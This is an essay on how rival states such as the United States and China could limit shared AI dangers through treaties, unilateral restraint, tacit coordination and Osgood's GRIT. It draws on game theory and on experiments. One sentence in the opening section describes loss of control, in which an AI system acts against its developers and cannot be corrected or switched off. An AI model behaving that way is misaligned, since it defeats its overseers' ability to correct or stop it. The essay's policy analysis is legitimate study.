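# Reciprocal unilateral restraint and formal agreements on shared AI threats

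## What a treaty provides and what rivals can do without one

Reciprocal unilateral restraint is a way for rival states to limit a shared danger without signing a treaty. One state limits its own conduct, and the other responds with a limit of its own. American and Soviet leaders tried versions of it during the Cold War. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China both face dangers from AI that neither can contain alone, but they distrust each other too much to accept binding commitments easily.

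Some of these dangers come from third parties. A terrorist group could use an AI model to help design or produce a pathogen, and an epidemic that starts in one country soon reaches others. The model might come from an American or a Chinese company and the DNA from a supplier somewhere else. AI can also help criminals attack computer networks, and malicious code spreads easily through software that both countries run. Loss of control is a different kind of danger, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or switch it off. With access to the internet, such a system could do damage far from the company that built it. The last danger is mass deception with synthetic media, which is AI-generated audio, images and video. A forged recording of a leader ordering an attack could mislead the rival government as well as the leader's own public.

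Most shared AI threats are weakest-link problems, in which protection depends on the least careful participant. If DNA suppliers in one country screen every order for dangerous sequences and suppliers in the other screen none, an attacker will order from the second. Each government therefore has a stake in the other's domestic safeguards, and a treaty is the obvious way to secure them.

### What a formal agreement supplies

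A formal agreement is a negotiated text that binds its parties under international law. According to Kartchner and Pitman's *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (2002), such a text usually specifies the weapons it limits, the rules for counting them, how long the limits last, how the parties may amend them, and when a party may withdraw. The obligation is mutual, so neither side has to restrain itself first and hope the other follows. Many treaties also provide for verification, or checking whether a rival keeps to the limits, and some create a standing body where the parties can argue over doubtful cases.

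Legislatures usually have to approve treaties. An American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a Russian one needs a majority of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, according to Bunn and Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998). Approval makes the commitment a domestic legal duty that the next president inherits, rather than just a predecessor's preference. Approval can also take years. The Duma received START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1995 and still had not approved it when Bunn and Holloway wrote in February 1998.

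Delay matters more when the technology is changing. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005) warned in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, that by the time negotiators agree on which missiles to ban, new evidence may suggest that the reasoning behind the ban was wrong. The problem would be much worse for a treaty about AI models, because developers replace them every few months.

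A treaty adds little enforcement. Kartchner and Pitman point out that very few treaties contain specific remedies for violations. The injured party can withdraw, impose sanctions, rebuild its forces or, at the extreme, go to war, but apart from withdrawal, all of these are open to a state that never signed a treaty. Even a plain breach may go unanswered. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Ronald Reagan, gave an example in the agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984). The Soviet Union was building a radar several football fields large near Krasnoyarsk, which Adelman thought incompatible with the treaty limiting missile defences. Reagan reported it in January 1984 among seven violations and probable violations, and the public reaction, by Adelman's account, was muted. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank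 sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington generally avoids acting on breaches in order to protect the arms control process, and keeps to agreements that its opponents have dropped. That probably overstates the pattern, but the radar case shows that detecting a breach and responding to it are separate problems, and that a treaty helps mainly with detection.

### Why states so often do without

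These costs may help explain why states mostly cooperate by other means. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. They range from oral deals to detailed executive agreements. In his account, a treaty differs because a government stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more credible. Governments choose informal agreements when they would rather not make so visible a pledge. This lets them avoid a ratification fight, act quickly and quietly, and revise or renounce the arrangement later. They use informal agreements for major issues too, as Washington and Moscow did to end the Cuban missile crisis. However, because these agreements are easier to abandon, they reassure the other side less.

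Lipson's reasons explain why states prefer informal deals to treaties, but not why rivals so rarely limit their weapons at all. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this rarity to what it calls the transparency–security trade-off: inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect.

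Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches and may respond. Suppose first that the watcher has only its own satellites and spies. A deal can then hold if, in slightly simplified notation,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success gives the cheater G more than it would get after the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is what the cheater could lose. The deal saves value S by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the watcher can offer up to S as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the arming succeeds, because success becomes obvious, or if it fails and the watcher detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the future.

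Suppose, for illustration, that S is 1, λ and k are both 0.1, and there is no discounting. If the gain G is 3, cheating is worth 0.2, and the deal holds as long as the watcher would catch at least about one failed attempt in nine. If the gain doubles to 6, the watcher must catch more than four in ten.

Where satellites and spies fall short of that threshold, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, enough inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspections usually reveal more, and beyond a certain point the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. No deal is possible if meeting the threshold requires more openness than that.

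Three historical cases support the theory. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of global arming in the past two centuries. Still, a theory that fits a few well-known negotiations may miss other reasons for failure, such as domestic politics.

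Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and does not resemble anything civilian. An AI model is much more like the cyber weapon, because it is a file that runs on the same kind of computers as ordinary commercial software. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to give up a technology's valuable civilian uses to curb its military ones. But the inequality does not require a signed agreement. Unwritten restraint can meet the same condition as a treaty without inspections if each side can see enough from outside and understands what the other expects.

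Coe and Vaynman also set aside as uninteresting the case in which a state would not arm even without a deal. For AI, that case is arguably the most interesting one. A government that makes its DNA suppliers screen orders protects its own population first and gains little by secretly stopping, so it needs no deal to continue. But if states slowed work on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, a state that cheated might gain a great deal, and the problem of detecting cheating would return.

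### Arms control without agreements

Unwritten cooperation between enemies has been part of arms control since the field's early years. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects rival definitions from 1960 and 1961. Robert Bowie's definition covered "any agreement among several powers" to regulate their military capability. Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), started from the interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Their definition, which became standard, does not mention agreement.

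Schelling had already argued in the 1960 essay that if mutual abstention counts as arms control, the superpowers had a good deal of it. Their bombers kept to certain lines on patrol. Neither side jammed the other's military communications. Both seemed likely to avoid nuclear weapons in a limited war, even while their officials denied that such a limit existed. He thought that none of this required trust, and that pretending to trust might make the common interest harder to see.

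Without a treaty text, each side has to infer the limit from the other's behaviour, so the limit must be simple and obvious, preferably all-or-nothing. Two rivals can converge on "no nuclear weapons" far more easily than on a ceiling for explosive yield. Schelling admitted that such limits are insecure, since neither side has even nominally promised to honour them.

Adelman turned the idea into a policy proposal. Washington and Moscow would each adopt measures as national policy and discuss them with each other, without concluding a treaty. He thought this would be quicker and easier to modify, and there were precedents. The United States was already avoiding steps that would undercut the two SALT accords on strategic weapons, as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. NATO had decided on its own to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons from its arsenal.

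The precedents are uneven. The SALT policy was conditional on Soviet conduct, but it relied on texts that negotiators had spent years writing. NATO made its withdrawals without a negotiated text, and Adelman names no Soviet step in response. His motives also call for some caution, because critics were attacking Reagan as the first president in twenty years without an arms accord, and The New York Review of Books described the essay, which *Foreign Affairs* published that winter, as part of something resembling a coherent campaign for a new approach. Adelman foresaw that conservatives would fear one-sided concessions and that liberals would suspect a plot to kill arms control, and he answered that he meant to supplement treaties. He saw blandness as the approach's greatest liability, because nobody would celebrate an agreement that did not exist.

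### Telling the forms apart

Unilateral restraint is a limit a state puts on its own conduct without a prior promise from its rival. The other forms differ in how, if at all, they tie that limit to the rival's behaviour.

Rivals take parallel domestic measures when they adopt similar rules at home, each for its own reasons and regardless of what the other does. For example, two governments might both require labels on AI-generated video because each worries about fraud against its own citizens. (Adelman's "parallel policies" were different because he wanted the two sides to consult and, where possible, reciprocate.) In tacit coordination, rivals adjust their conduct to each other without an agreed text, as the bomber crews did.

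Graduated reciprocation, or GRIT, is the psychologist Charles Osgood's 1962 plan for starting reciprocal restraint between rivals. One side announces unilateral steps, invites the other to respond in kind, and takes larger steps if it does. A player using tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

A political statement is a public commitment by governments, joint or separate, that creates no legal duty. It can still be useful because, as Kartchner and Pitman note, even a non-binding agreement lets the parties spell out what each expects of the other. But it consists of words, whereas Bunn and Holloway define reciprocal unilateral measures as actions. A government can make a statement or change its conduct without doing the other. Vague statements can also cause disputes. Adelman recalls that after the 1974 Vladivostok understanding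 on strategic arms, the two sides disagreed over whether it covered cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

Some analysts doubt that rivals will reciprocate unilateral restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy counts the belief that others will follow American restraint among the enduring myths of arms control. Kartchner and Pitman warn more mildly that a unilateral step comes with no guarantee of reciprocation and may give away bargaining leverage. The objection applies most strongly to GRIT and tit-for-tat, and hardly at all to parallel domestic measures, which are worth having even if the rival does nothing.

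Parallel measures and tacit coordination can look identical from the outside, because in both cases two countries have similar rules. They differ in whether either country would change its rule if the other dropped its own, which is rarely easy to establish. The table sets out the differences, building on Bunn and Holloway's comparison of treaties, declarations and unilateral measures.

| Form | Who moves first | Does the step depend on the other side? | Is there a text? | How rivals check conduct | What leaving costs |
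|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal agreement | Both commit together | Yes, by its terms | Negotiated and binding | As the text provides, often with inspections or data exchange | Following the withdrawal procedure; damage to reputation; the other side's limits |
| Political statement | Either side, or both jointly | Sometimes | Public, with no legal force | Usually no agreed procedure | Embarrassment |
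| Unilateral restraint | The state that limits itself | No | At most its own announcement | Whatever the rival can observe | Little, unless the rival has answered |
| Parallel domestic measures | Either; the order does not matter | No | Each country's own rules | Published rules and public evidence | Repeal at home, and the loss of the protection |
| Tacit coordination | Either, often by degrees | Yes, each continues while the other does | None agreed | Intelligence and public evidence | The other side's restraint |
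| GRIT | The initiator, publicly | Not at first; later steps grow with the response | The initiator's announcements | Steps the rival can see for itself | The initiator's credibility and any restraint it has won |

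## How reciprocity can hold without a contract

Rivals can keep to an unwritten limit if each expects to lose more from the other's response than it would gain by breaking the limit. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate (here, keep the limit) or defect (break it) without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) uses the standard values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, though only their relative sizes matter.

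If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the current one. It can stand for the chance that another round will happen or for how much the player cares about the future. The harshest way to enforce cooperation is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects for ever. Against grim trigger, a cooperator gets 3 in every round. A defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Averaged over the future, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

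R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which means d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. This inequality compares the gain from cheating with the weight placed on future payoffs, rather than with the chance of getting caught, as Coe and Vaynman's did. That makes it easy to see what happens when a breach stays hidden.

Suppose the other side takes k rounds to discover the breach and respond. The cheater then collects 5 for k rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes

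dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The ordinary game has k = 1. If k is 4, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. A state that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 will keep a limit if its rival would discover a breach within six rounds, but not if discovery would take seven.

Even this assumes that the rival can still hurt the cheater after discovering the breach. If the breach has already given the cheater a lasting advantage, the cheater may keep collecting 5 whatever the rival does, and then no value of d is high enough. The detection delay therefore has to be shorter than the response window, the time a state has to respond before a breach becomes decisive.

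Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players expect defection, defecting remains the sensible choice at any value of d. Rossetti and Hilbe report that people in experiments cooperate more when cooperating would be worthwhile even for a player who thought the other equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With the standard payoffs, d must be at least 0.6 to meet this stricter condition. A state that is unsure of its rival must therefore give the future more weight than one that already trusts it.

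Cooperation can also break down when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both should defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. This could matter for AI if either government believed that the race for the most capable systems had a finish line. In practice, people cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. In one experiment that Rossetti and Hilbe describe, participants played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and even at the end of the experiment, cooperation stayed high until the eighth round. One explanation is that a player who thinks the other might be willing to reciprocate has a reason to keep cooperating for a while.

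### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger deters cheating well, but a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the other side does, but when one of two tit-for-tat players misreads the other, they start taking turns retaliating.

Suppose both players are cooperating and the first mistakes a cooperative move for a defection. In the next round, the first player defects while the second cooperates. Each then copies the other's last move, so they keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round. A second misreading can restore cooperation, but it can just as easily lead to constant defection. In the long run, the four possible combinations of moves occur equally often, and each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

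Making mistakes rarer delays the decline but does not change that average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, the technical term for such errors. He also showed that a player can remedy this by adding some unconditional generosity, without inviting exploitation.

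Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar conclusion in 1992 by simulating populations of competing strategies. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) reports that tit-for-tat was not the final winner once players could make errors. Generous tit-for-tat did better. It always returns cooperation but forgives about 30 per cent of defections, according to Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*.

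A short calculation shows why the figure is not higher. Suppose a player forgives a fraction g of defections, and its rival cares almost as much about later rounds as about the current one. The rival could defect once and then go back to cooperating. It would get 5 in the first round and, on average, 3g in the next, because it gets 3 if the other player forgives it and 0 if not. Two rounds of honest cooperation would have given it 6. The trick therefore does not pay as long as 5 + 3g is no more than 6, which means forgiving at most one defection in three. (Constant defection would pay only if g were above one half.)

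This modest generosity raises payoffs substantially. If each player misreads one move in a hundred and forgives 30 per cent of the defections it sees, the long-run average payoff is about 2.98, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat. Forgiving unpredictably helps, because a state that always overlooked the first breach would let its rival commit one without consequence.

People seem to learn for themselves to forgive occasional errors. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduce people's cooperation when their partner plays strict tit-for-tat. In other noisy experiments that Rossetti and Hilbe review, participants tended to treat a first defection as an accident and retaliated only after several. But there is little experimental evidence that people use win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move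 that went well and changes one that went badly. This strategy recovers from an error within two rounds, and it did better than tit-for-tat in the simulations in Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people don't use it because it restores cooperation only after a round in which both sides defect, which makes its user's intentions hard to read. A government's intentions would presumably also be hard to read if it broke a limit in order to restore it.

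Governments also find it harder than laboratory players to tell what the other side has done. George Downs and David Rocke examine this difficulty in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). They define tacit bargaining as trying to influence a rival through conduct rather than diplomatic exchanges. A state that attempts it may be uncertain about both the rival's aims and its actual weapons programmes. A cut in the rival's arsenal could be a response to the state's own restraint or the result of a budget decision taken years earlier. A state that misjudges the reason may offer too much or retaliate for something the rival did not do.

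Still, there is some evidence that great powers reciprocate. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman measured how Washington, Moscow and Beijing responded to one another, using records of Cold War events scored by how friendly or hostile they were. They found that reciprocity was common. But such records mix statements with actions and cover all of diplomacy, so they are better evidence that these governments return friendliness and hostility than that they match each other's limits on weapons.

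### When the problem is not a prisoner's dilemma

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides are tempted to cheat. Some shared threats don't create that temptation, and a government that assumes they do may choose the wrong remedy. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma with two other games, using illustrative payoffs for one state.

| Game | Both restrain themselves | Only the rival does | Only this state does | Neither does | What helps |
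|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Quick detection and a response that costs the cheater |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Confidence that the rival will restrain itself |
| Restraint pays regardless | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Information and technical help |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to catch a hare. A state has no reason to cheat a reliable partner, because it gets 3 if both restrain themselves and only 2 if it cheats. But a state that restrains itself alone gets 0, so with these payoffs restraint is worthwhile only if the state thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will do the same. Threats of punishment add little, because each side mainly needs to see that the other intends to cooperate. A joint statement or a visible first step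 may be enough to show this.

In the last game, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, as is plausibly the case with DNA screening. The rival's choice still matters, because this state's payoff falls from 3 to 1 if the rival does nothing. However, reciprocity cannot change the rival's mind, because a state that threatened to stop screening in retaliation would be threatening to harm itself, and nobody would believe it. If the rival is neglecting its own interest, it probably lacks information, money or technical capacity, which another state can help with.

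These categories are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, because a state knows its own payoffs better than its rival's. A government willing to keep a limit with a reliable partner may suspect that its rival would cheat if it could.

### Making restraint believable

Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) starts from this suspicion. Some states are trustworthy, meaning they prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other side, and some are not. A trustworthy state can identify itself by making gestures that are small enough for it to risk but that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating.

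The payoffs in the table show why such a gesture must require a greater sacrifice from an untrustworthy state than from a trustworthy one. Suppose the trustworthy state faces the stag hunt and the untrustworthy one faces the prisoner's dilemma. If either persuades its rival to show restraint, the trustworthy state moves from 1 to 3 by reciprocating, while the untrustworthy one moves from 1 to 5 by cheating. Simply spending money therefore proves nothing, because the untrustworthy state gains 4 from its rival's confidence, compared with 2 for the trustworthy state, and would be willing to spend more. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for a surprise attack might work, since a state that never meant to attack gives up little.

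Kai He (2025), in *US-China Reassurance*, recommends that Washington and Beijing start with public commitments and move gradually to deeds. The United States might reduce close-in surveillance near China, for example, and China might hold fewer unannounced exercises around Taiwan. Either side could start alone, but if the other did not respond, the initiator might feel betrayed and confidence could fall. Rivals and domestic audiences can also mistake reassurance for weakness.

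How convincing a gesture is may depend on how the sender bears its cost. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classifies signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A leader who makes a public promise ties his own hands, because he will lose political support if he breaks it. If a government builds bomb shelters to show that it is prepared to fight, they are a reducible cost, because it pays for them now but recovers part of the expense through lower losses if war comes.

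Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Average rating at no, low and high cost |
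|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost by keeping its word | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

A small reducible cost made the threat more believable. For the other signals, a small cost was no better than none, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests a lack of resolve. High sunk costs and tied hands raised credibility, but the improvement from high installment costs over none was too small to rule out chance. Comparisons between mechanisms are less reliable than comparisons within each, because the wording must have had some influence on the ratings. A threat with no cost is the same under every mechanism, yet its ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45.

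The participants were also not policymakers, though that may be a minor problem. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that sunk costs and tied hands influenced the judgements of members of Israel's parliament as well as the public. A more serious limitation is that both studies concern resolve, meaning a willingness to fight, while a state that wants to demonstrate restraint has to convince its rival of nearly the opposite.

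Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adapt the four mechanisms to that purpose. They imagine that the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any rival and go on doing so indefinitely. A rival that fears for its survival might attack first. To prevent this, Washington would want to show that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. (This is a narrower idea than unilateral restraint in general, since it limits how a state would use powerful AI and not whether it builds it.)

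Two problems weaken any such signal. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second is the type shift problem, where a government's aims can change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes possible.

In their model, sunk and installment costs do not distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Both want to avoid an attack while they are still vulnerable, and the aggressive state gains more from getting through that period, so it will accept any cost that the restrained state would accept. The same problem arose in the example above, where the cheat could outbid the honest state.

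Tied hands and reducible costs can work, but for a different reason. If the penalty for breaking the promise were at least as large as what the aggressive state could gain from its advantage, even that state would keep its word, and the rival would not need to know which kind of state it faced. But the penalty may be too small. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might have no means left to punish a state so powerful.

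Patell and Guest therefore consider putting assets in escrow, which means handing them to a third party that returns them only if the state keeps its promise. For instance, the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. The number of chips Congress would agree to place abroad might be too small to deter an aggressive government with powerful AI from doing so, and such a government might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the idea is far outside normal policy.

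Even a sufficient penalty may fail if the rival expects American aims to change. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive and, in this version of the model, goes on to exploit its advantage. Let c be the harm a preventive war would do to the rival, and V the harm domination would do to it. The rival holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, it attacks whenever p is above 10 per cent. Regular diplomacy may help a little by giving the rival fresh evidence about American aims, although private assurances are easy to give even when they are insincere.

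These results describe the hardest case, in which everyone is sure that the United States will gain the advantage. Patell and Guest think the real situation is likely to be easier. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to having it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up within a few years, so the promise would only have to last until then. Under those conditions, restraint only has to be convincing enough to make waiting look better than war. The problem scarcely arises for many other limits. For example, a government that secretly stopped enforcing labels on AI-generated video would gain no lasting power over its rival.

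## Osgood's GRIT proposal and its experimental tests

Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation, but it cannot restart it between rivals who are already hostile, because two players who both defect will copy each other's defections forever. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Charles Osgood proposed GRIT as a way for one side to break roughly this kind of deadlock.

Osgood modeled GRIT on the arms race. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he wrote that a state that escalates deliberately acts without waiting for its rival, moves gradually, and provokes the rival into responding. GRIT keeps those features but uses them to reduce tension. In a 1961 talk at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he found hope in how quickly each superpower imitated the other's moves, since they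 might imitate peaceful ones too.

### The habits of thought behind the plan

Osgood blamed the arms race partly on habits of thought he believed everyone shares. One, which he called psycho-logic, was the urge to keep judgements consistent, so that if we are good, our enemies must be bad. People then excuse their own government for doing what they condemn a rival for, such as sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border. They also misread events. Osgood recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could hardly believe that Russia and China had become enemies, and suspected a communist trick.

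Stress makes this worse because anxious people fall back on their most familiar responses just when they need new ones. People also prefer not to think about unpleasant possibilities, and a distant danger such as nuclear war influences them less than an immediate reward such as an arms contract.

These habits help explain why Osgood put deeds before negotiations. A government that expects the worst of its rival will discount what that rival says. He told his Harvard audience that words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them. Each deed should be peaceful in itself and give the other side something to copy. For example, the United States could make its early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that it did not intend to strike first.

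### The plan step by step

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six ground rules from the 1962 book, and Osgood listed ten in 1983. In the order a government would apply them, they amount to the following:

1. **State the general intention.** The government announces that it is adopting a policy of reducing tension. It cannot mix this policy with threats, because each would make the other less believable.
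2. **Announce each step and invite a response.** The government describes the step publicly before taking it and identifies it as part of the policy. It asks for some response but does not specify exactly what, since that would sound like a demand with a threat behind it.
3. **Carry out the step on schedule.** The government does so whether or not the rival has promised anything in return.
4. **Keep the steps small, varied and easy to check.** They should cover different fields and regions, so that no single part of the country's defences becomes much weaker and the rival has several ways to respond. The first steps belong where tension is lowest.
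5. **Persist.** The government continues for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. Osgood compared this to pounding a nail.
6. **Match the risk to the response.** If the rival makes a genuine concession, the next step can be larger. If not, the steps stay about the same size.
7. **Keep the ability to retaliate.** No step may remove the capacity for a devastating nuclear response or for a proportionate response to a conventional attack.

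Osgood wrote that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other's moves and sometimes leading, sometimes following.

GRIT differs most clearly from tit-for-tat when the rival does not respond. If a friendly move gets an unfriendly reply, a tit-for-tat player defects, while a government using GRIT makes another small friendly move and explains why. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the initiator loses 1 point with every unanswered friendly move, because it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get from deadlock. It gains 2 points over deadlock in each round of mutual cooperation, so three such rounds would make up for six unanswered moves. The initiator would never recover its losses if the rival were content to keep defecting and collect 5 points a round.

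### Laboratory tests

Psychologists tested GRIT with games in which a programmed opponent could follow it exactly. Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies. GRIT produced more cooperation than the other three, but its advantage faded near the end.

There are at least two possible reasons. Players may have sensed that the game was almost over, which left them less future cooperation to protect. Or they may have learned that the friendly moves would continue anyway and stopped trying to earn them. The first explanation would worry governments only if they foresaw a last round. The second would mean that persisting with friendly moves, one of Osgood's central rules, gradually makes them less effective.

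Osgood intended GRIT for rivals who already distrust each other, so a test that begins with strangers may be too easy. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes a test closer to those conditions, a controlled experiment on whether small conciliatory moves, honestly announced in advance, would lead an adversary to reciprocate even after a deadlock of distrust. The results gave the plan some support, though the experiment tested only part of it.

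GRIT combines several kinds of message with a pattern of moves, and Lindskold and colleagues tested in 1986 which messages mattered. They found that GRIT needed the general announcement of a cooperative policy to work, but not the other messages. This fits Osgood's view that the rival must understand each step as part of a wider change. But players in a laboratory have not heard years of insincere peace proposals from their opponent, so a general statement probably counts for more there than it would between governments.

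Another experiment, in 1995, tested whether GRIT would work better if it were more conditional. Its 120 subjects played a prisoner's dilemma with six choices instead of the usual two, which allowed for degrees of cooperation. The simulated partner used either GRIT or a combination of GRIT and tit-for-tat, with varying amounts of communication. Adding tit-for-tat brought no advantage.

All of these experiments were small. If Lindskold and Collins divided their participants evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals played against each strategy. A 1988 experiment that applied GRIT to bargaining had 60 participants, all men. Experiments this small can reveal a large difference between strategies, but their estimates of its size are imprecise.

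### How two rival publics react

A leader who takes the first step also has to defend it at home. Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, tested how the American and Chinese publics might react to such a step. In April and May 2023 they surveyed 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens, using samples designed to match each population on sex, age, ethnicity and geography.

Respondents imagined a trade war in 2025 that was costly to both countries. One country, chosen at random, removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods and called on both to work towards ending the trade war. The other country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or refused to remove any. The table shows the percentage of respondents who approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

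| Size of the response | Americans, after a US first step | Chinese, after a Chinese first step | Americans, when the US responds | Chinese, when China responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77 | 76 | 67 | 79 |
| $100 billion | 79 | 76 | 72 | 77 |
| $50 billion | 63 | 67 | 69 | 84 |
| None | 60 | 63 | 45 | 70 |

Americans wanted their country to reciprocate a Chinese concession. Their approval was 27 percentage points higher when Washington matched the concession than when it ignored it. The preference was weaker among Chinese respondents, whose approval rose by only 7 points with a matching response, which could easily be due to chance. A $50 billion response raised their approval by 14 points, a gain too large to attribute to chance.

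The first two columns matter most for GRIT. When the rival gave back only half as much, approval of the first step was 16 points lower among Americans and 9 points lower among Chinese respondents than when the rival matched the concession, and barely higher than when it gave nothing. Quek and Yeung suggest that people sort responses into those that at least match their own country's concession and those that fall short. People may also give more weight to what their side gives than to what it receives.

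That is a problem for Osgood, who thought any form of genuine response would be enough. The rival might offer a modest concession in good faith, and the initiator's public might treat it as a refusal. But 60 per cent of American and 63 per cent of Chinese respondents still approved of their country's first step when the rival gave nothing in return. An initiator that persisted for a while might therefore keep majority support, though the survey covered only a single exchange.

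Nationalists in both countries tended to support whatever their own side did in response, and it was mainly the other respondents who objected when their country did not reciprocate. A government that listens mostly to nationalists would face little pressure to reciprocate.

Tariffs are also an easy case, because removing them can benefit the country that does so, and respondents read in the scenario that the trade war was hurting both sides. Support might be lower for limits on AI that seemed to let the rival get ahead. In an earlier survey of 850 Americans in August 2018, Yeung and Quek found that support for lifting import limits fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when respondents learned that China would gain more than the United States. It fell by only 0.29 points when the partner was an unnamed country.

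### From participants to governments

The laboratory results show that people can reciprocate persistent, well-explained cooperation even when they could gain by exploiting it. It's less clear that governments would. A government has more to lose than a laboratory player and is less certain what its rival has done. It also has to reconcile ministries, armed forces and allies that disagree about what the rival's step means.

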